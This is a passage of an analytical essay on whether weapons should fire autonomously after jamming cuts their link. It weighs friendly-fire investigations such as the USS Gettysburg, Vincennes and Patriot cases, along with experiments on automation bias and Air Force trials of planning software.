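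Russia's use of such drones also supports the claim that jamming alone can defeat a force that depends on links. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, Beskrestnov says that two zones of electronic interference over Kyiv stop Shaheds that rely on satellite navigation or radio control, but that autonomous ones still hit the city. However, a drone that only used its camera to reach a building someone had chosen would have the same advantage, so this supports autonomous navigation more than autonomous choice.

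Recognition remains the weak point. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, says automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on pictures from cheap cameras can tell a tank from a person but can't tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian.

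### When the scene has changed

Critics of prior orders object that nobody can foresee everything that might happen after the link fails. A ceasefire may begin, an airliner may divert through the zone, or friendly troops may capture the vehicles that a drone is hunting. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a system error on a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could turn a drone into a threat to friendly forces or civilians. More detailed orders help only with events that someone thought of, and each added rule can conflict with the others.

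Supporters reply that weapons have long acted on old decisions. A cruise missile may fly for an hour after launch, and a naval mine may wait for months. Both explode without further approval, and most governments accept them.

The cruise missile is a good precedent for completing an attack, since a person has usually chosen the building it will hit. It is a weak precedent for a platform that searches for its own target. The naval mine is closer, because the people who lay it do not know which ship will set it off. But governments limited mines for this reason. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of those who laid it, and an anchored one to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. Both rules work like an expiry, triggered by elapsed time in the first case and by an event in the second.

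An uncrewed aircraft could be better than a mine, because it can check a contact's behaviour, turn back and accept a cancellation once its link returns. It can also cover far more ground and pursue what it finds, so a mistake can harm people who were nowhere near the original target. Ukraine, which has as much reason as anyone to fear jamming, does not let its long-range drones select their own targets. The Kyiv Independent says there is no chance of this changing soon, because the drones spend too much time over Russian cities.

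## Whether the picture is right when weapons are fired

Both a drone that picks its own target and a person who decides from a screen can choose the wrong one. A ship's captain, a control aircraft's crew and a program applying prior orders would all probably fire at a friendly jet if the picture showed it as an incoming missile and nothing contradicted that. The three arrangements differ in how likely somebody is to notice the mistake and whether that person can stop the shot. The best public evidence comes from official investigations, which compare what a crew believed with what was there.

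### The Gettysburg's night in the Red Sea

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser was defending the carrier's strike group against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected safely, and the second narrowly missed another. A year later, the Navy released four investigation reports on the Truman's deployment, and the one on this incident was the most heavily redacted, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

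The Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the whole group but had operated with it on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It had returned to the Red Sea three days earlier and took no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched on the evening of the shooting. The air wing's briefing on air defence did not reach every unit involved.

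Air Force Times reconstructs the evening from the report in universal time, three hours behind local time. The strikes began at around 17:00. Link 16 was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the group against drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had raised his concern with his superiors.

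The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones and had reports of more drones in the air, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. When the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Anything still flying towards the group therefore looked suspicious. Between 23:25 and 23:26, the Gettysburg fired at two contacts that its crew took for anti-ship missiles.

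### Why the jets appeared as unknown

Each jet should have identified itself in at least two ways, by replying to IFF and by reporting its own position over Link 16. The Gettysburg had trouble with both. According to TWZ, its operators told investigators that IFF faults were frequent, including outdated replies and encrypted replies that did not appear on the display. The strike group had mostly not addressed these faults.

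The Washington Times (2025) reports that the cruiser's operators also changed shifts while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning. Like the operator in the earlier example, they saw unknown contacts and had no reason to blame their own equipment.

Link 16 had been working again for more than two hours when the cruiser fired, so the three-hour outage alone does not explain the error. But investigators found that the link's performance had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, and they listed a separate fault in handling the position and identity reports that friendly aircraft broadcast. These reports, the most useful messages on the link, can therefore fail to reach the operator's screen even when the link is working.

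The ship's radar picture also had a gap. The Gettysburg's helicopter was landing, and the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. If a radar loses an aircraft and finds it again, the computer may start a new track without the old identity. The E-2D Hawkeye overhead, a control aircraft that could have helped fill the gap, was having problems with its own radar.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives more detail in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote several months before the Navy published its report and relied on people he does not name. By his account, one operator did receive a valid encrypted reply from the jet before the radar coverage shrank. Another recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of saying it aloud, and the report got stuck in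 the computer. Eyer says that known software faults held up encrypted IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and reports of radar emissions.

The official findings confirm the problems with IFF, the position reports and the radar coverage, but the published quotations do not confirm Eyer's account of the individual operators. If he is right about the software, the ship had fewer independent checks than it seemed to have. Suppose IFF replies and Link 16 position reports each fail to reach the display 5% of the time. Both would be missing for one aircraft in 400 if the failures were independent, but for one in 20 if a single software fault caused both.

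The same weakness can disable an automatic safeguard. According to Eyer, the ship automatically queries a target before every launch, and its missile system will not fire if it receives a valid encrypted reply. That safeguard works only if the reply gets through. An uncrewed aircraft with a rule against firing at friendly contacts would have the same problem.

### What state CEC was in

Accounts differ on CEC, the network for sharing radar measurements. Eyer says it was down that night and that the ship had failed to report this. He adds that a working CEC would have ruled out the mistake.

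The report's published passages do not settle whether CEC was running at 23:25. One of the faults quoted by TWZ, "IFF not correlating with CEC", implies that it was running at some point in the deployment. A list of the ship's defects includes "CDEC", which the news coverage does not explain. A Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online reports that the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment, affecting tracking, identification and weapons coordination, but it doesn't name the system. The safest conclusion is that CEC was either down or unreliable at matching identities to tracks.

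Eyer's claim that CEC would have prevented the shot is too strong. The Gettysburg's crew knew the jet's position accurately enough to hit it with a missile. They lacked its identity, which extra radar measurements do not supply. CEC could still have helped if other ships' radars had kept the track going while the Gettysburg's coverage was reduced, because a "friendly" label from earlier in the evening might then have stayed attached to the track.

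### Almost five minutes without an order to stop

Like the captain, the strike group's admiral and his battle watch captain, the officer who stood in for him, could have prevented the engagement. They supervised the Gettysburg through command by negation, so the cruiser could act unless one of them objected.

At 23:25, the group's lawyer noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly forces, on what the display had shown as an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." By then it was too late for "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, to save the first jet. Air Force Times reports that, according to the investigation, the battle watch captain did not order the ship to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that some calls to cease fire went out, but people ignored or did not hear them.

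The second jet was about a minute behind the first. To protect it, someone on the carrier had to notice the error, understand it and get a veto through within that minute. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

The second crew survived because their pilot switched on the afterburners, not because of any order. The missile's motor burned out before it could catch the jet, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and exploded in the water. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

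The crew of the first jet had watched the missile leave the ship and assumed it was meant for a drone. They knew their aircraft was friendly, but when the missile turned towards them they had only seconds left. Eyer says that people on the carrier also knew the jet was friendly, and that one of them said so on the air defence circuit, but not forcefully enough to get through.

### Faulty equipment or a faulty decision

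The investigation put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision it called "neither reasonable nor prudent". It found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain his understanding of it. It also found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shot.

The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shooting to insufficient joint training, weak support for the captain from his crew, and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention the equipment, but a Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shooting correcting faults in the Aegis system.

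Both explanations can be true. With working IFF, the same tired crew would probably not have fired, and a better-prepared crew might have caught the error despite the faults. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral Wikoff, came closest to combining the two explanations when he wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. A commander might reasonably accept any one of the problems (a weak link, unreliable IFF, a reduced radar, an inexperienced team) for a night, but together they are dangerous because each removes a check on the others.

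Reports that the Navy "relieved" Hodges do not necessarily mean that it fired him, since the word can describe any handover of command. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) states that he left the ship on 30 January 2025 after finishing his tour.

The case weakens the argument that a commander's approval protects friendly aircraft, because a human approved both shots. Software would not necessarily have done better. Eyer describes the ship's task that night as killing anything "not positively identified as friendly", which is close to "weapons free". A program with the same rule and the same data would have fired at both jets, and perhaps at the third.

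### USS Vincennes and a reused track number

TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out that the Gettysburg had far better sensors and networks than the USS Vincennes, an earlier Aegis cruiser, had in 1988. But the Vincennes, too, tracked its target accurately and misidentified it.

On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz, the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had told the captain that an Iranian F-14 was descending towards the ship. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing on a civil route and sending a civil transponder code. The captain, who had the authority to fire, had less than four minutes to decide. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the ship's combat system had worked and that crew members under stress had misread or distorted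 its data to fit the attack they expected.

One operator had also reported a military transponder code associated with Iranian F-14s. It was probably a genuine reply from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, picked up because the operator's equipment was still set to listen at that distance.

A change of track number added to the confusion. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, while another American ship, the USS Sides, reported it as 4131. The computers merged the two tracks under 4131. The network then gave 4474 to a distant American naval aircraft that was descending. Anyone on the Vincennes who called up the old number would have seen a falling altitude and could have taken it for the airliner's. Some later analysts think this explains the reports that the airliner was descending, but nobody has proved it.

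Merging the two tracks was correct and removed a duplicate from the picture. The danger came from reusing the abandoned number within minutes, while people might still remember it. A network can reduce that danger by keeping such numbers out of use for a while, or by having operators repeat a contact's position along with its number before anyone fires.

The captain of the Sides had much the same track of the aircraft but came to the opposite conclusion, that it was no threat. His ship, unlike the other, was not in a gun battle.

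### Two helicopters under a control aircraft's watch

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of an E-3 AWACS, a radar aircraft that does a similar job to the E-7A, was controlling the area.

A controller on the E-3 had been in contact with the helicopters and had correctly marked them as friendly. The radar then lost them when they flew among mountains, and their symbols later disappeared from the display. When the lead F-15 pilot reported a radar contact, a different controller answered that he saw nothing there.

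Other checks failed too. The helicopters and the fighters were using different radio frequencies. The helicopters' transponders sent a code that was right outside the no-fly zone but wrong inside it. A second, encrypted check produced no lasting friendly reply, and investigators never fully explained why. The F-15 pilots then flew past to look and mistook the Black Hawks, which carried large external fuel tanks, for Iraqi Hind helicopters.

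Under the rules of engagement, the pilots could shoot down Iraqi aircraft in the zone once they had identified them. People on the E-3 could have stopped them at any time during the roughly eight minutes between the first contact report and the shots. But the controllers treated the pilots' sighting as reliable, and the pilots took the lack of any objection to mean that no friendly helicopters were there.

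The 1994 case is the most direct evidence against assuming that a control aircraft adds a second, independent opinion. In an arrangement like the one at Woomera, an E-7A operator who simply accepts what the fighter's crew reports does not add a second identification. The case is weaker evidence where the control aircraft's crew must actively approve each shot, because the E-3's controllers only had to stay silent for the attack to go ahead.

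### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets. On 23 March 2003, one shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system's criteria for such missiles were so broad that they also covered a jet descending towards its base. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, so it sent no reply to correct the mistake.

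The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment and had no direct link to its battalion headquarters. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

Of these cases, this one is most like an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link. The battery had only its own sensors, a description of the target written in advance, and standing permission to defend itself. The description was wrong for that place and time, and nobody with a wider picture could point this out. A crew was present, but it had little information the software lacked.

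On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 over Iraq after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The failure began one step earlier than in the Tornado case, with a false track instead of a wrong label on a real one. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later criticized the poor performance of IFF and the lack of a good common picture among the air defence units. It also found that the batteries had operated largely automatically.

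### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. U.S. Central Command, which directs American forces in the region, said Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot the jets down in an "apparent friendly fire incident". According to its statement in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time.

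Central Command did not say what kind of weapon hit the jets. The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, one at each F-15E. The newspaper cited three people who knew the first findings, and Reuters could not verify the account, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Ryan reports in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* that other unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, and that Central Command declined to comment further. The two versions may not conflict, since a country's air defences can include its fighters.

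The newspaper's sources also said that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. If so, one wrong identification led to the loss of three aircraft. Approving an attack on a whole formation after examining only its leader carries the same risk.

*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service figures list the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire. This confirms the type of loss but not its cause. No investigation report appears to be public, so it is unknown what the Kuwaiti display showed, whether the jets' transponders were replying or who gave permission to fire.

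The opposite error had occurred in Kuwait the day before. No radar detected the Iranian drone that hit Port Shuaiba and killed six American soldiers, and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The Army's investigation assigned no blame. A different weapons control order would not have helped, because there was no track to apply it to. The attack may have made the defenders quicker to fire the next morning, but there is no public evidence that it did.

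### The cases side by side

| Case | What the picture or crew indicated | What was there | Who could decide | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | A descending F-14 | A climbing airliner | The ship's captain | Reading and identifying a good track |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Unknown, then Iraqi, helicopters | US Army helicopters | The F-15 pilots; the E-3's crew could object | Passing on an identity that one controller had |
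| Tornado, 2003 | A missile attacking radars | A British jet | The battery's crew, in self-defence | Classification by rules that were too broad |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | A US Navy jet | A Patriot crew with a largely automatic system | The track itself |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown contacts, then missiles | Two US Navy jets | The ship's captain; the admiral's staff could object | Identification, then the order to stop |
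| Kuwait, 2026 | Hostile aircraft, according to press reports | Three US Air Force jets | Not public | Identification; the cause is not public |

In most of these cases, the defending side already had the correct information. It was in the Vincennes's recordings, in the memory of a controller on the E-3 and, if Eyer's sources are right, on the Gettysburg's air defence circuit. A reliable way of getting that information to the person about to fire would have helped more than additional sensors.

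This supports keeping platforms connected and counts against firing after the link has failed, when nobody can pass on a correction. Supporters of prior orders can rightly answer that a platform on its own also escapes other people's false labels. In the Tornado case, though, isolation did not protect the battery from a bad classification, because the error was built into the battery's own rules.

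The cases also suggest that the power to veto a shot is a weaker safeguard than a requirement to approve it. On the E-3 and the Truman, people who could have objected did not do so in time. Someone who can only veto a shot has to notice the problem unprompted, whereas someone who must approve it at least has to answer a question. But the captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg wrongly approved shots, so requiring approval does not guarantee a proper check.

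### What investigations leave out

All these investigations began because something had gone wrong. Nobody convenes a board when a captain correctly shoots down a missile, or when an operator hesitates over an unknown contact that turns out to be an airliner. The cases can therefore show how a wrong shot happens, but not how often, or which of the three arrangements leads to the fewest mistakes.

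Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends heavily on whether one counts targets engaged or observations of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board credited Patriot with successfully engaging nine ballistic missiles that year. Adding the two friendly jets makes 11 targets, of which 18% were friendly. But the board also noted that Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war, and wrong shots were extremely rare by that measure. The 18% figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to trust a Patriot launch, while a pilot flying past a battery would care about the rate per observation.

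There is no error rate for the Red Sea campaign, because the Navy has not published how many times its ships fired in response to attacks or how many friendly contacts they considered and spared. On the night of the Gettysburg's mistake, the strike group hit four real threats and one friendly jet. By then, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times, according to Air Force Times.

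Mistaken shots that miss also attract less attention. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea targeted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone by mistake, and its missiles failed to reach it only because of a technical malfunction, according to Ubirata Online. The ship misidentified its target, as the Gettysburg did, but the incident left no wreckage or casualties.

Hindsight also distorts investigations. Investigators know which report was correct and can trace it back through the system, while the crew had to find it among dozens of others. The Navy judged the Gettysburg's captain on the "totality of information" available to him, which was more than he was aware of when he fired. The Navy was also investigating its own people and equipment, and because of the redactions, outsiders cannot check how fairly it divided the blame.

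None of these shots came from an uncrewed aircraft that had lost its link, so the record is weak evidence of how such aircraft would perform. A fair comparison would need recordings of every contact that came close to being a target, including those nobody fired at, and what each one turned out to be. The Vincennes's computers already saved enough data in 1988 for investigators to reconstruct the airliner's climb.

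## Whether a human decision catches errors

Without such recordings, the best evidence on how often people catch a machine's mistakes comes from experiments. The case for human approval depends on how often they do, because a person who agrees with whatever the software proposes delays the decision without making it safer.

A person checking a machine's advice may tend to accept it when it is wrong, which is called automation bias, or to reject it when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. Automation bias might lead a captain to approve a shot at a friendly jet that software has labelled as a missile. It also includes doing nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion might lead a captain to hold fire against a real missile that the software has identified correctly.

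### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians from a nine-country survey who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had some university education.

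Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to check the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail in each partly obscured picture. After they answered, an adviser usually recommended an identification, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

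The table covers the AI's advice on the easier pictures, where participants could still see enough to check it.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after the AI gave the right answer, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of trials in which the AI was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

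The last row is the most useful for judging human approval, because it counts only the trials with an error to catch. Cadets adopted the AI's mistake about one time in 12, and civilians more than one time in six.

The 44% figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. Four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI, so the cadets should have received its advice on about 524 of the easier pictures. The analysis covers 516 trials, which suggests that it includes trials in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. The figures for wrong advice may be too low for a similar reason, since a cadet who had already made the AI's mistake could not switch to it. Kahn and colleagues also warn that an unchanged answer may show confidence in one's own judgement rather than distrust of the AI.

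Training could plausibly explain the cadets' better results, but the study does not prove it. The cadets had scored 77% in the practice rounds, while the civilians scored 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap in results remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The study measured how people responded to advice, not whether a person and a machine together identify more aircraft correctly than either alone.

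Other experiments suggest that people check more carefully when the task resembles their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. This is encouraging for trained crews, although these were not studies of air defence.

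Errors are harder to catch when a machine is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If software mislabels one contact in 1,000, an operator who sees 20 a day will see a wrong label about once every 50 days, and agreeing with the software will be correct the rest of the time. A ship's crew might do worse than the cadets, who received wrong advice about as often as right advice and so had much more reason to stay alert.

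### The Air Force's tests of planning software

The US Air Force has run larger trials with professional battle managers. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), companies spend two weeks writing software for a simulated battle. Battle managers advise the programmers and work through problems with and without the software. The Air Force held three rounds in 2025.

| Round | Task | People without the software | With the software | Quality |
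|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable against an object | Baseline | One seventh of the decision time; three times as many valid solutions | Similar error rates |
| July | Choose a weapon for a target | About 16 minutes; 3 options | About 8 seconds; 10 options | Similar error rates; about 70% valid for one company |
| September | Plan a course of action, including support such as refuelling | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | People 48% valid; best software 97% |

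The April figures come from an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). It notes that crews worked without the software first and then used it in similar scenarios, so some of their improvement could have come from practice.

The July times and numbers of options come from Major General Robert Claude, who took part and was quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. They imply that the software was 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, said it was 16 times faster in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and an airman quoted in the same article remembered the task taking about 10 minutes without the software. The accounts may describe different runs or different parts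 of the task. Researchers also collected data on the operators' workload, but the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* gives no figures for it.

Some of the July recommendations would not have worked. Claude gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor despite cloud. He concluded that a human would have to check the options "for the foreseeable future". But two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, a checker would have to find 90 bad options per problem, and checking all 300 at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes. The software ranked its options, so a person would look only at the top few and rely on the ranking for the rest.

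The September result is the most striking and needs the most caution. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the percentages but doesn't identify who judged the plans. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the Air Force judged them. Neither account says whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software.

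The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that that tool's makers had reworked the data and spreadsheets so the software could read them. The people received about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One of them had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. An experienced crew working with its usual systems would probably have done better than 48%.

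All three rounds tested planning, not the decision to fire, although the April task came closest to testing that decision because it included working out which actions were permitted. In the Air Force's scheme, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. The trials also compared people and software mainly as planners, but a person who approves an engagement has to find errors in a plan they didn't make. The published accounts describe no trial in which the organisers planted wrong recommendations and counted how many the operators accepted.

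Two rounds in 2026 did not fill this gap. In May, the Air Force combined the three tasks. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six in that time with the software. The operators also served as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting directly behind them, so they were judging tools they were helping to improve. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way.

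The next round took place in July, according to a photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Its scenarios included rules of engagement that changed during the battle, and laboratory software measured the crews' work with and without the new tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports faster decisions but gives no accuracy figures.

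### How many aircraft one person can supervise

A person who checks well for one aircraft may not check well for eight. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the US Air Force's acquisition office, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that Cropsey also called the mental load on operators in general already "literally overwhelming". Cropsey offered no measurements, but he helps run the office that buys these aircraft and has little reason to exaggerate their problems.

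Proposals range from three to eight collaborative combat aircraft for each crewed fighter, and Trevithick says it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. In demonstrations so far, each person has controlled fewer. *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A's ground operator controlled only that aircraft. In the F-22 and E-7A trials, nobody controlled more than two real aircraft. These flights show that a person can control such aircraft, but not how much worse the person's decisions become as aircraft are added.

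A simple formula gives an upper limit:

N = 1 + (time an aircraft can go unattended) / (time each decision takes)

Suppose each decision takes ten seconds. If each aircraft can then go unattended for 110 seconds, as on a quiet patrol, one person could supervise 12. If each needs a new decision after 20 seconds, as in a fight, the limit falls to three. A pilot who spends half his time flying and defending his own fighter could supervise six on patrol and one in a fight. One person might therefore be able to supervise eight aircraft on the way to a battle but not during it.

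If eight aircraft send the pilot requests at the same moment, the last request waits 70 seconds for a decision, during which the patrol's contact flies 17.5 kilometres. The pilot can shorten the wait by deciding faster or by letting software choose which requests he sees, but both weaken the human check.

Cropsey wants the decision to be "largely intuitive" for the person in the fight, and compares it with a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use. This would help a pilot who has to choose quickly, but if the screen shows only one recommended target and a button, he has almost nothing to help him detect an error. Smaller staffs can also make errors harder to catch. Using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000, according to Kahn and colleagues.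 That leaves far fewer people who might know that a particular target is wrong.

### Why a fused picture is hard to check

The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. In the harder pictures, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could fully verify the advice. Kahn and colleagues left those pictures out of their comparison of errors. A captain who sees only a fused track is closer to the harder case, because the track shows him the result of an error but not its cause.

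Suppose that over a long campaign software wrongly labels 20 friendly aircraft as hostile. In five cases, it ignores a flight plan that the captain can see on his screen. In the other 15, a sensor or radio fault has corrupted the data that both the software and the captain rely on. Suppose the captain catches 90% of the errors for which he has contrary evidence. With independent evidence on every contact, he would let two of the 20 errors through. With only the fused picture, he would let through 15 or 16, even if he were just as careful. The operators on USS Gettysburg who did not know that IFF was faulty were in much the same position, as was the Patriot crew whose system displayed a missile that did not exist.

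One remedy is to display uncertainty. When the computer cannot determine whether two aircraft crossed paths or turned away from each other, the screen could show both possible identities for each track. The captain would then know to wait or look for more evidence. But the same software calculates the uncertainty, and counting the same data twice would make the display understate it.

In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers had described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and 4.6% when they had described it as still in testing. Civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The researchers chose the right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as thoroughly tested was no more accurate. The result therefore shows only that cadets pay attention to such labels. A false label could mislead them as easily as an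 accurate one might improve their decisions.

Information about sensor health can expose errors that the fused track hides. In the earlier IFF example, a silent contact was probably hostile if the equipment worked but probably friendly if it was faulty. A line on the display showing how many known friendly aircraft were not replying could therefore change the decision. It would also remain after a change of shift, when a spoken warning might be forgotten.

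A source that does not rely on the same sensors and software is better still. It could be a live camera image from the uncrewed aircraft or a radio call to whoever is directing friendly flights. A second officer looking at the same track on another screen is not an independent source.

The order in which people see the evidence may also matter. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. An identification officer could likewise record his own assessment before the software displays its answer, so that any disagreement is visible. The patrol's captain has time to do this, but a crew facing a missile 33 seconds away does not.

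Explanations are a less reliable way to help operators catch errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A paragraph of reasons beside every recommendation could therefore make operators more confident but no more accurate.

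A force can test its checks by planting false tracks and wrong labels in exercises and counting how many get through. This would also give operators practice at catching errors they rarely see in normal service.

### Attacks that people prevent

Supporters of human approval can reply that people also stop wrong attacks. The cadets' results give this some support, since the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in only 8.3% of the trials in which they could have been misled. On the night the Gettysburg's crew fired at two friendly jets, they also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

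Such cases seldom leave a record, because the log shows only a friendly aircraft that flew past and nobody has to explain what the software recommended. Sometimes nobody can tell whether the person was right. The War Zone recalls a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. He did this before it could help fly the aircraft, so the flight could not show whether he had prevented an accident or rejected a useful tool.

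A record of refusals would also have to include the mistaken ones. Suppose software recommends 1,000 engagements, of which 990 are right and 10 are wrong, and a person rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. That person prevents nine wrong attacks but also refuses about 50 right ones. Near a busy airway in peacetime, sparing nine airliners would easily justify those refusals, many of which would only delay a shot until someone had looked again. During a missile attack, there may be no time to look again, and one wrongly refused shot could lead to the loss of the ship.

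## What platforms can agree on without a reliable link

When a person rejects a mistaken recommendation to fire on a friendly aircraft, the refusal protects that aircraft only if it reaches the platform that is about to fire. Jamming can block that message. It can also cut the platforms off from each other, so two uncrewed aircraft that had divided the contacts between them cannot tell whether the division still holds. Computer scientists have proved limits on what any group can agree on over an unreliable link, and these limits apply to crews as well as software.

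### Two generals and a messenger

The best-known version of the problem is a story that the computer scientist Gray introduced in 1978. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, retell it as the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army camp on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. They have no plan to attack yet, and their generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

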